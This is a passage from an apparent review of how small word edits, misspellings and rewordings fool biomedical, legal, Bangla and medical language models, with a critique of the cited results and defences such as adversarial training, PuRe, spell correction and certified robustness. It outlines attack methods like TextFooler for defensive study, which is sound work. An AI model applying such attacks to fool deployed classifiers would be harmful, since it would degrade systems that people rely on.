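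Comparisons of models that follow written instructions also have to use the same wording for each model. Ceballos Arroyo (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, found that switching between valid instructions for predicting a patient's death changed both overall performance and the gaps between demographic groups.

### Disease and chemical names

In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) compared how well BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT mark disease and chemical names in two biomedical datasets, NCBI-disease and BC5CDR. They fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds.

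The main attack adapts TextFooler. It leaves the disease or chemical name alone and replaces the words around it with near-synonyms until the model mislabels the name. An attack succeeds fully if the model mislabels the whole name, and partially if it mislabels at least half of it. The first two results for each dataset are shares of the names that the model originally labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Result | BERT | BioBERT | SciBERT |
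|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | Full success | 20.2% | 20.9% | 26.4% |
| NCBI-disease | Partial success | 29.3% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| NCBI-disease | Surrounding words changed | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| BC5CDR | Full success | 38.8% | 37.9% | 45.0% |
| BC5CDR | Partial success | 45.9% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| BC5CDR | Surrounding words changed | 12.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% |

BERT and BioBERT share an architecture and a vocabulary. The attack's full success rates against them differ by less than one point, about as much as the rates varied between seeds, and which model has the higher rate depends on the dataset. Further pretraining on biomedical text therefore made little difference to how often the attack worked, although on BC5CDR the attack succeeded against BioBERT with fewer word changes than against BERT.

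SciBERT was clearly easier to fool than BERT. On BC5CDR, attacks fully or partly succeeded on 98% of the names SciBERT had identified correctly, compared with 85% for BERT. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that SciBERT's scientific vocabulary may be the reason, since the model might cope less well when ordinary English words replace the words around a name. But SciBERT was also trained on different text, with no books or Wikipedia, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the training text. Beltagy and colleagues had trained a version of SciBERT on the same papers with BERT's vocabulary, and attacking that version too would have helped separate the two effects.

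The paper reports no scores on unedited text, so SciBERT may have been attacked on harder names, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If SciBERT got 3% more names right than BERT on NCBI-disease, and the attack flipped all of those extra names, its success rate would rise only from 20.2% to 22.5%.

A second attack replaced the name itself with another of the same type, such as "lorazepam" for "clonazepam". It succeeded on more than 99% of names for all three models on both datasets, too high a rate to rank them. This rate also overstates how badly the models handle a typical new name, because the attack tried up to 50 replacements and needed only one to work. If each replacement had an independent 10% chance of fooling the model, at least one of 50 would work 99.5% of the time.

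Mondal's results on adverse drug events are worse for BioBERT. The BBAEG attack's success rate, calculated as the fall in accuracy divided by the starting accuracy, is 36% against BERT, 48% against BioBERT, 43% against SciBERT and 38% against ClinicalBERT. BERT and BioBERT started with similar accuracy, so the example of the harder texts can explain only a small part of the gap between them. Mondal's results may differ from those of Dirkson and colleagues because Mondal's attacks could change drug and disease names as well as the words around them. If BioBERT relies more heavily on those names, its accuracy would fall more when they change.

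The most robust model in Mondal's test was RoBERTa, a general model, with a success rate of 19%.

### Court decisions

RoBERTa also did well in a comparison on legal text. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, Raj and Devi (2023) fine-tuned BERT, Legal-BERT and RoBERTa on three sets of court cases. The models predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation (ECHR), which of 14 areas of law a US Supreme Court case belonged to (SCOTUS), and whether India's Supreme Court accepted a petition (ILDC). Raj and Devi attacked the models with a method much like TextFooler.

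The last column below is the drop divided by the accuracy on unedited text. It equals the attack success rate only if the attacked cases are as easy as the full test set.

| Cases | Model | Unedited | After attack | Drop, points | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | BERT | 81.21% | 33.12% | 48.09 | 59% |
| ECHR | Legal-BERT | 83.42% | 36.27% | 47.15 | 57% |
| ECHR | RoBERTa | 79.27% | 36.05% | 43.22 | 55% |
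| SCOTUS | BERT | 68.33% | 36.42% | 31.91 | 47% |
| SCOTUS | Legal-BERT | 76.47% | 41.67% | 34.80 | 46% |
| SCOTUS | RoBERTa | 71.69% | 41.91% | 29.78 | 42% |
| ILDC | BERT | 67.24% | 22.59% | 44.65 | 66% |
| ILDC | Legal-BERT | 63.37% | 25.26% | 38.11 | 60% |
| ILDC | RoBERTa | 71.26% | 38.92% | 32.34 | 45% |

After the attack, Legal-BERT was 3 to 5 points more accurate than BERT on all three datasets. On SCOTUS, however, it had started 8 points ahead, so it lost more points than BERT did. Its advantage in attack success rate was only one to three points on the European and American cases, a difference that chance alone could produce with about 1,000 attacked texts per dataset.

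Raj and Devi attribute Legal-BERT's greater robustness to its legal pretraining, but the results on Indian cases fit this explanation poorly. Before the attack, Legal-BERT was less accurate than BERT on these cases, which Raj and Devi explain by a lack of Indian text in its pretraining, yet its robustness advantage was largest on them. RoBERTa, which had no legal pretraining, lost the fewest points of the three models on every dataset.

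BERT and Legal-BERT have the same architecture and were trained on the same labelled cases, but Legal-BERT has its own vocabulary. The paper doesn't report how many words the attack could change. All three models take only the last 512 tokens of each case as input. The average case has between 1,619 and 5,853 words, so the results describe a small part of each document.

### An extra round of labelled training

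Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it on one labelled task before another. This allows a closely controlled comparison, though it differs from domain pretraining because the intermediate texts have labels.

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, used three tasks: detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned ten general models on 600 examples of a target task, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples of a different, intermediate task. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and with A2T, a similar attack that uses gradients. The table shows results for gender bias, averaged over the two attacks and the possible intermediate tasks. Each cell gives the figure for direct training first.

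| Model | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.3% → 79.1% | 39.7% → 47.8% | 46.0% → 41.3% |
| BERT | 76.8% → 77.8% | 43.6% → 55.8% | 43.3% → 34.4% |
| BERT, larger version | 74.3% → 78.7% | 48.5% → 51.3% | 38.3% → 38.3% |
| RoBERTa | 80.7% → 79.1% | 46.5% → 55.7% | 43.2% → 35.0% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 80.7% → 81.7% | 50.3% → 46.3% | 40.1% → 43.8% |

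Across the ten models and three target tasks, the extra round raised the attack success rate in 25 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 25, it also raised ordinary accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The larger version of BERT gained four points of ordinary accuracy on gender bias, but the higher attack success rate cancelled the gain and left its accuracy under attack unchanged.

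The paper's text reports a 20.4% rise in GPT-2's attack success rate on hate speech. According to its table, the rise was on gender bias, and 20.4% is the relative change, equivalent to 8.1 percentage points.

This test is much better controlled than the legal one because both conditions used the same architecture, vocabulary, original pretraining, final labelled data and attacks. Turbal and colleagues also adjusted training length where necessary so that the models fitted the target examples about equally well. They suggest that the extra round of training makes models forget some of what they had learned, or teaches them shortcuts, but they didn't test either explanation. An extra round on unlabelled clinical notes might have a different effect.

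Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, looked for the same effect in already published models. They took ten pairs from the model-sharing website Hugging Face, each made up of a classifier and a fine-tuned version of it. Three of the pairs start from FinBERT. The researchers attacked every model with six methods, using film and product reviews.

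In the eight pairs with BERT-style models, the average attack success rate rose by 16.84 points after the extra fine-tuning. It fell in the two pairs with ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot which words in a text a second model has replaced. The average rise given in the paper's abstract is 12.60 points. If that figure covers all ten pairs, it is consistent with the 16.84-point rise and implies an average fall of about 4.4 points in the ELECTRA pairs.

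These rises are weak evidence that further training makes classifiers fragile, because the test texts often had nothing to do with a model's task. The two largest rises, of more than 30 and more than 35 points, came from a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets and a FinBERT model that sorts text by environmental, social and governance topics. An English film review has no meaningful correct label in either task. Qin and colleagues also define the attack success rate as the share of all edited texts that a model gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the edits. A model that had become worse at classifying general sentiment would therefore show a higher success rate even if the edits had no effect.

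They also tested whether the successor model inherits the original classifier's flaws. Attacks on the successor succeeded 78.57% of the time with texts whose edited versions had fooled the original, compared with 58.24% for the ordinary test texts. This suggests some inheritance, though a successor that misclassifies most reviews would produce a high rate on either set.

### Models for a single language

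Pretraining a model on one language narrows its training text, much as pretraining on one field does. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the sentiment of Bangla text, mostly from social media. BanglaBERT specialises in Bangla, and BanglishBERT is a variant for text that mixes Bangla and English. MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 cover Indian languages more widely, and XLM-RoBERTa covers about 100 languages.

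The table shows the attack success rates that remained after all the models had received adversarial training, averaged over four datasets and three forms of that training.

| Model | Paraphrase | Translation into English and back | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | 16.3% | 23.4% | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| BanglishBERT | 18.9% | 26.3% | 39.6% | 64.2% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 15.5% | 23.1% | 29.9% | 50.5% |
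| MuRIL | 9.2% | 12.8% | 20.6% | 40.2% |
| IndicBERTv2 | 16.7% | 21.9% | 33.0% | 57.7% |

The two dedicated models were the easiest to fool with word swaps. BanglaBERT's disadvantage nearly disappeared when the attack paraphrased whole sentences, where IndicBERTv2 did slightly worse than BanglaBERT. A fifth attack, which swaps words using XLM-RoBERTa's suggestions, almost never worked on any model.

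Ahmed and colleagues credit MuRIL's robustness to its broader vocabulary, but they didn't vary the vocabulary separately. Architecture is another possible cause, because both dedicated models use ELECTRA's design. The comparison also counts against Qin and colleagues' suggestion that learning to spot replaced words protects a model from word swaps.

Even MuRIL's lead is hard to interpret without accuracy on unedited text. In one dataset, about cricket, 1,515 of the 2,085 texts are negative, so a classifier that labelled everything "negative" would be right 73% of the time and have an attack success rate of zero. MuRIL probably isn't that extreme, but a milder preference for the most common label would also lower the success rates of attacks against it. The experiment used a single random seed and includes no results from before the adversarial training.

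### Robustness to new kinds of text

The attack results seem to conflict with an earlier, more optimistic finding. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained transformers lost much less accuracy than older kinds of network on text from sources unlike the training data.

Both findings can be true because Hendrycks and colleagues compared pretrained transformers with models that lacked such pretraining, whereas specialist and general models both have it. They also measured accuracy on texts that differed naturally from the training data. A classifier can handle those texts well while a search still finds a few words that fool it.

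Another of their findings, that more diverse pretraining data can improve robustness, fits the attack results better. RoBERTa was trained on far more varied text than BERT, and it was more robust than the specialist models in both Mondal's test and the legal one. MuRIL and XLM-RoBERTa were also trained on a wider range of languages than the Bangla models. Diversity isn't the only possible explanation, since RoBERTa was also trained for longer and on more text than BERT. But among these older encoders, a better general model seems to offer more protection than a specialist version of BERT.

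### Medical versions of large language models

Comparisons of large language models vary greatly in quality. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT on 100 medical exam questions, before and after changing the wording. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are encoders with about a hundredth of Llama 3's parameters. They don't normally generate answers, and Alkaeed used all the models without fine-tuning, so it is unclear what the encoders' scores measure.

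The scoring is also a problem, because Alkaeed measured how closely each answer resembled the correct one in wording or sentence vectors, and acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation. The two measures also give conflicting results about which model is more robust. After changes in sentence structure, BioLlama3 kept a slightly higher score than Llama 3 on one measure, but on the other its score fell by 8.0 points, compared with 2.8 for Llama 3. Alkaeed nevertheless calls BioLlama3 the most robust model.

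Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) made a much fairer comparison in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* by pairing seven medical models with general models of the same family and size. They tested the models on 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, DiagnosisQA and MedQA. A language model wrote ten rewordings of each question, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The researchers filtered the rewordings using three models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a clinician reviewed those that passed, which left 1,761 of the 2,000.

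For a question x with a set V(x) of approved rewordings, they measured

$$\text{sensitivity}(x)=\frac{1}{|V(x)|}\sum_{x'\in V(x)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq f(x)\big]$$

Sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer. The table gives the medical model's average sensitivity minus the general model's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the medical model was less stable.

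| General model | Medical model | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MedQwen2.5 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MedQwen2.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MedQwen2.5 | −1.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-Biomedical | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedLLaMA3.2 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedLLaMA3 | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | BioMistral | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Only the 5.2-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). This is weak evidence, because 14 comparisons would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about 28% of the time if they were independent. Six of the seven medical models were less stable on MedQA, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. On DiagnosisQA, the medical models were more stable in four pairs and less stable in three.

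Differences in accuracy again did not match differences in stability. Qwen3-Biomedical answered 72% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 56% for Qwen3. Yet at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct on 37% of questions for Qwen3-Biomedical and 32% for Qwen3. On DiagnosisQA, the medical model was only four points more accurate but was more stable, with such changes on 18% of questions, compared with 28% for Qwen3.

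Medical training also didn't reliably make models robust to changes in medical wording. Replacing clinical terms with everyday language was among the most disruptive changes for many medical and general models, while expanding or shortening abbreviations had less effect.

Compressing the models affected the results about as much as medical training did. To save memory, the researchers compressed each model's parameters to 4 bits in the main experiment, then repeated part of it without compression. On DiagnosisQA, rewordings changed 7% of Llama 3.1's answers and 9% of MedLLaMA3's with compression, but 3% and 10% without it. On MedQA, the gap between the same two models shrank from four points to one without compression. The gap between Qwen2.5 7B and its medical version on MedQA was 5.2 points with compression and about six without it, so compression doesn't explain the one significant result.

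## Training and correction methods that reduce sensitivity

Domain pretraining does not reliably protect against small edits, so a developer who needs protection has to add it in fine-tuning or clean up the text beforehand. Entity masking and gradient reversal reduce the influence of particular spurious features, and layer-by-layer correction adjusts a model's final prediction. Other methods target broader types of edits, such as misspellings or synonym swaps.

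### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss on the training texts as written. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the most damaging allowed version of each text:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L_\theta(x',y)\Big]$$

Here x is a training text with correct label y, S(x) is the set of its allowed edited versions, and L_θ is the loss of a classifier with parameters θ. Suppose a text has three allowed versions, with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. Training on random versions would reduce the average loss, 0.53, while adversarial training would reduce the largest, 1.2.

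Finding the worst edit to a sentence requires a search, which took TextFooler 12 classifier runs for the seven-word headache example. The worst edit can also change whenever the classifier's parameters do. Developers therefore often run an attack once, add the edited sentences to the training data with their original labels, and fine-tune on the mixture. This only approximates the objective, because those edits were the worst ones for an earlier version of the classifier.

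A faster alternative changes the vectors instead of the words. In *FreeLB* (2019), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues add a small change δ to a text's token vectors X, and replace the inner part of the objective with

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_\theta(X+\delta,\,y)$$

where ε limits the size of the change. Vectors can change continuously, so the gradient shows which way to move. FreeLB repeats the second and third steps below several times for each batch of texts:

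1. It starts with a small random δ.
2. It runs the classifier forwards and backwards. The backward pass gives one gradient for the parameters, which FreeLB stores, and another for δ.
3. It moves δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. With a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, a step of 0.1 adds (0.06, 0.08). If δ is now longer than ε, FreeLB shortens it to ε.
4. It averages the stored gradients and updates the parameters once.

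Zhu and colleagues call adding δ to word vectors strictly stronger than editing text, because δ can produce vectors that belong to no word. That is true only if the limit ε is large enough to include word swaps as well, since another word's vector may be farther away than ε. A misspelling can also split one token into four, which no change to the existing vectors can imitate.

FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on unedited text rather than to defend against attacks. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the larger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

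### Retraining the biomedical models

Moradi and Samwald ran their attacks on the training texts of the five biomedical tasks, mixed the edited texts with the originals, and fine-tuned the four specialist models again from the start. The table gives the gains in points, averaged over models and tasks.

| Edits in the training data | Gain on attacked text | Gain on unedited text |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 11.6 | 1.3 |
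| Word swaps | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Both | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Average of the three | 11.3 | 2.4 |

The attacks had originally cost the models about 20 points, so training on both kinds of edit recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

Moradi and Samwald do not say whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained models, so it is unclear how much of this is protection against a new attack. If they reused the texts that had fooled the old models, almost any new model would do better on them, because the edits in those texts were chosen to fool the old models specifically.

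One result fits this explanation. Training on misspellings alone raised the average score over both kinds of attack by 11.6 points. If scores on texts with word swaps had not improved, the score on misspelt texts would have had to rise by 23 points, to about 90, which is slightly above the same models' score on unedited text. Training on misspellings must therefore have helped with word swaps too. Protection may really carry over from misspellings to word swaps, but reused test texts would produce the same pattern.

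The same attack programs made the training and test edits, so even with fresh attacks, the experiment would measure resistance only to the kinds of edit used in training.

The gain on unedited text may come from more training data. It was largest on the sentence-similarity task, which has 675 training pairs, and smallest on the sentence-role task, which has 190,000 training sentences. Moradi and Samwald suggest that complex tasks need more examples. They did not include a control group with random edits, so their results don't show whether the edits needed to be adversarial.

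In *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) sorted 3,140 patient notes into 18 specialties. They added edited notes to the training data only if the edits lowered the probability of the correct label without fooling the classifier. They argue that training on edits that did fool it would push the boundary between labels further from its true position. They report a 15.1% improvement in accuracy, but with so few notes per specialty, extra data alone could explain much of the improvement.

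### Attacks on the retrained model

Adversarial training helped much less in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, where the researchers searched for new misspellings after training. With one character edit allowed per film review, they tried every possible swap, deletion, insertion and keyboard error inside the longer words. This cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. After adversarial training, accuracy under the same attack was still only 47.0%. With two edits, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 20.2%, lower than the original's 24.6%. The retrained classifier had learned the misspellings in its training data but was not robust to misspellings of other words.

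The gain of 1.2 points came from a general model on a different task, so it is not directly comparable with 11.3. The test was also harsher because the search covered all possible single edits.

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues trained detectors of spam text messages on some kinds of edit and held out others for testing. The resulting protection carried over almost completely to new edits from the same family, but much less well to a family that alters text in a structurally different way. The same may well be true of clinical classifiers, so a hospital that trains one on misspellings should still test it separately on brand names and paraphrases.

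Salman and colleagues improved protection by combining an adversarially trained model with others that had different designs and tokenizers. Their most effective rule flagged a message even if only a minority of the models classified it as spam. The rule caught more altered spam but also raised more false alarms.

### Removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, changed the model instead of its training examples. In BERT's final layer, the token vectors of a sentence tend to share one dominant direction, and common words such as "the" lie closest to it. Their method, PuRe, removes that direction from every sentence. If X has one row per token and v₁ is the dominant direction, scaled to length one, the new vectors are

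$$X-(Xv_1)v_1^{T}$$

For example, two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the dominant direction (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the difference between the tokens remains. PuRe then combines the tokens into one sentence vector using self-attention that has no parameters of its own. Developers fine-tune the model as usual, without edited examples.

The table compares BERT classifiers on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Wang and colleagues measured training time on another dataset and reported it as a multiple of the time ordinary fine-tuning takes.

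| Training | Unedited accuracy | After TextFooler | After TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 1.0 |
| FreeLB | 92.15% | 10.76% | 36.63% | 2.6 |
| PuRe | 90.88% | 30.37% | 47.17% | 1.2 |

PuRe did much better than FreeLB, though TextFooler still succeeded on two-thirds of the sentences that PuRe had classified correctly. Across six datasets, PuRe lowered accuracy on unedited text by 0 to 3.5 points.

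Wang and colleagues think attackers exploit the dominant direction, but removing it alone left BERT with only 10.27% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, and using only the new way of combining tokens left it with 16.09%. The large gain came from using both.

Randomness also contributes to PuRe's accuracy under attack. PuRe estimates the dominant direction with random projections, so the same text can get slightly different probabilities each time. With an exact calculation, accuracy under the TextFooler attack fell from 30.37% to 24.49%, and on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, it fell from 17.22% to 3.86%. Random outputs can make it harder for an attack to find successful edits without making the classifier's decisions more reliable. The standard attacks that Wang and colleagues used don't average over several runs, and a tester who did might find more successful edits.

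Adding edited sentences to the training data was also less effective than PuRe. Wang and colleagues used attack examples to expand the SST-2 training set to up to five times its original size, but the benefit levelled off at around four times. PuRe was less effective on newer text-generating models. It raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to only 9.06%, or to 13.18% when it removed three directions. All the models tested were general models with under a billion parameters, so the effect on a specialist model is unknown.

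### Correcting the spelling first

CharacterBERT tolerates some misspellings because it builds word vectors from characters. A developer can get a similar effect without changing the classifier by correcting the text before classifying it.

The main proposal in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* is a small network that reads a misspelt sentence and predicts the intended words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so "warfarin" and "warafrin" get the same representation. When letters are deleted or inserted, the network has to rely on the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence.

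The network knows only 10,000 words, so the researchers tried three ways of handling the rest. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

| Correction | Unedited | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Network, unknown words left alone | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Network, second network for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
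| Network, unknown words replaced with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The corrector that replaces every unknown word with "a" gave better protection than the most accurate version, which uses a second network. The first got 10.6% of words wrong and the second 6.9%, but replacing every unknown word with "a" gives an attacker fewer distinct inputs to try.

Replacing unfamiliar words with "a" would be risky in specialised text, where the important word is often a rare one. If two unfamiliar drug names both become "a", the classifier can't tell them apart, so the correction causes undersensitivity. There was a hint of this on MRPC, where BERT's accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the correction network altered correctly spelt names.

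Hassan and colleagues describe the same tension in biomedical text, which is full of abbreviations, gene symbols and chemical names that a corrector may wrongly change. *Synthetic4Health*, a project to generate artificial clinical letters, found that a general-purpose tool could correct "healhty" but might mistake clinical terms for errors. Correctors also need context to catch mistakes that form another word, because a dictionary misses them. *Automatic Correction of Real-Word Errors in Spanish Clinical Texts* gives the example of "there" for "three".

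Correction can still help a great deal where errors are common and individual words matter. According to *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025), correction raised F1 for marking named entities in surgical pathology records from 0.60 to 0.85. It made little or no difference in the tests on aged-care notes and PDF abstracts, where the classifiers labelled whole documents. Correction does not reduce sensitivity to synonyms, because they are correctly spelt.

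### Guarantees for every listed synonym

A damaging edit may exist even when an attack fails to find one. The median film review in the IMDB collection has 10³¹ possible versions under one common set of word swaps, far too many to check. Certified methods instead calculate a limit on how much the allowed swaps could change the output.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bounds. For each position in the text, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each component of the word vectors across the original word and its listed synonyms. It then calculates the lowest and highest values each layer could output, up to the label scores.

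Take an invented classifier that reads "severe headache" and has these word vectors:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| headache | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| migraine | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| cephalalgia | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| severe | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| intense | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The classifier adds the two words' vectors to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs "adverse event" if 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is above zero. The original text scores 1.8. "Headache" and its two synonyms have first numbers from 0.6 to 1.0 and second numbers from 0.1 to 0.4. For "severe" and "intense", the ranges are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.5. Adding the ranges puts h₁ between 1.0 and 1.5 and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.9. The lowest possible score combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂:

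$$2(1.0)-0.9-0.5=0.6$$

This is above zero, so all six combinations of the listed words keep the label "adverse event".

The bound is below 1.1, the lowest score that any real combination reaches, because the calculation allows for a nonexistent word with the first number of "cephalalgia" and the second number of "migraine". If the classifier subtracted 1.2 instead of 0.5, the bound would be −0.1 and would no longer guarantee the label, even though no listed swap could flip it.

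The guarantee covers only wordings on the list, so it does not apply to "severe head pain" or the misspelling "severe haedache". It also does not cover "no severe headache", where the label should change. The guarantee does not ensure that the list itself is correct. If someone had listed "relief" as a synonym for "headache", a certified classifier would have to give both the same label.

Jia and colleagues first considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, which would have made robustness automatic. But neighbours also have neighbours, so 19,122 of 50,000 words would have shared one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

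They instead trained classifiers to minimize a combination of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table shows results on IMDB for a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which the bounds prove that the classifier labels every allowed version correctly.

| Training | Unedited | After a search | Certified |
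|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy of the second network lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range for a robustness figure. Its training method lowered ordinary accuracy by eight points and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. Computing the bounds for 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

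Interval bounds have not worked for BERT-sized models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers, until they are too loose to use. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) tightened certification by also limiting how quickly the gradient can change, and certified 90.7% accuracy on a Yahoo dataset. Their method covers only convolutional networks and LSTMs, which are both older designs. They also point out that many certified methods assume the developer knows which synonyms an attacker will use.

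### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle larger models because it needs only their outputs. It makes many random versions of a text by swapping words for listed alternatives, runs the classifier on each version, and outputs the most common label. With T(x) for a random version of x, *CluCERT* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(T(x))=c\big]$$

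The guarantee comes from the overlap between the random versions of the original text and those of the edited text. Suppose "headache" and "migraine" each have ten equally likely replacements and share eight of them. Swapping one word for the other changes the probability of any label by at most 0.2. If 90% of the random versions of the original text get the label "adverse event", at least 70% of those for the edited text do too, so the majority label stays the same. After two such swaps, the overlap is 0.8², or 0.64, and the minimum is 54%. After three, the minimum is 41%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

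The developer has to estimate the 90% from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Classifying each text also requires running the classifier many times.

*SAFER* (2020) applied this method to synonym swaps, and its results depend heavily on the test. Its random-synonym training worked well against synonym attacks in experiments by Chen and colleagues, who drew the training and attack swaps from the same lists. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on SST-2, a BERT model trained with SAFER had 7.58% accuracy under TextFooler, barely more than the 6.32% without it. The weaker result may be because TextFooler used words outside SAFER's lists, but the tasks also differed.

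The loss in ordinary accuracy also varies. BERT lost less than half a percentage point in both of those studies. But *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* shows SAFER's accuracy falling from 96% to 82% as its robustness increases, and attributes the drop to lists that link many unrelated words.

### When stability becomes undersensitivity

All these methods train a classifier to give the same label to every text in the allowed set. If some of those texts contain edits that change the correct label, the classifier learns to ignore those edits. Training BERT with SAFER lowered the success rate of synonym attacks but raised that of antonym attacks, and Chen and colleagues found that smaller training batches strengthened both effects.

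They tried to prevent this by training on both kinds of edit. For each text x, they made one version with synonyms, x_s, and one with an antonym, x_a, and added two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L+\alpha\,d(x,x_s)+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

Here d is the distance between the model's vectors for two texts, and α and β set the weight of each term. The first new term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until its distance from the original is at least m.

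This balanced training lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 37% to 27% and that of antonym attacks from 57% to 35%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. SAFER protected better against synonym attacks, so avoiding undersensitivity meant giving up some of that protection. The antonyms in training and testing were also of the same kind, so the model might do worse with a changed number or an added "not".

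None of these experiments used a specialist model, but choosing edits is harder in specialised text. Moradi and Samwald used word vectors that may not separate opposites, and they kept the original labels when they trained on the edited texts. If swaps such as "decreased" for "increased" reached the training data, the models learned to overlook reversed findings. This would not show up in the gains of 11.3 and 2.4 points, because neither test was designed to include edits that change the correct label.
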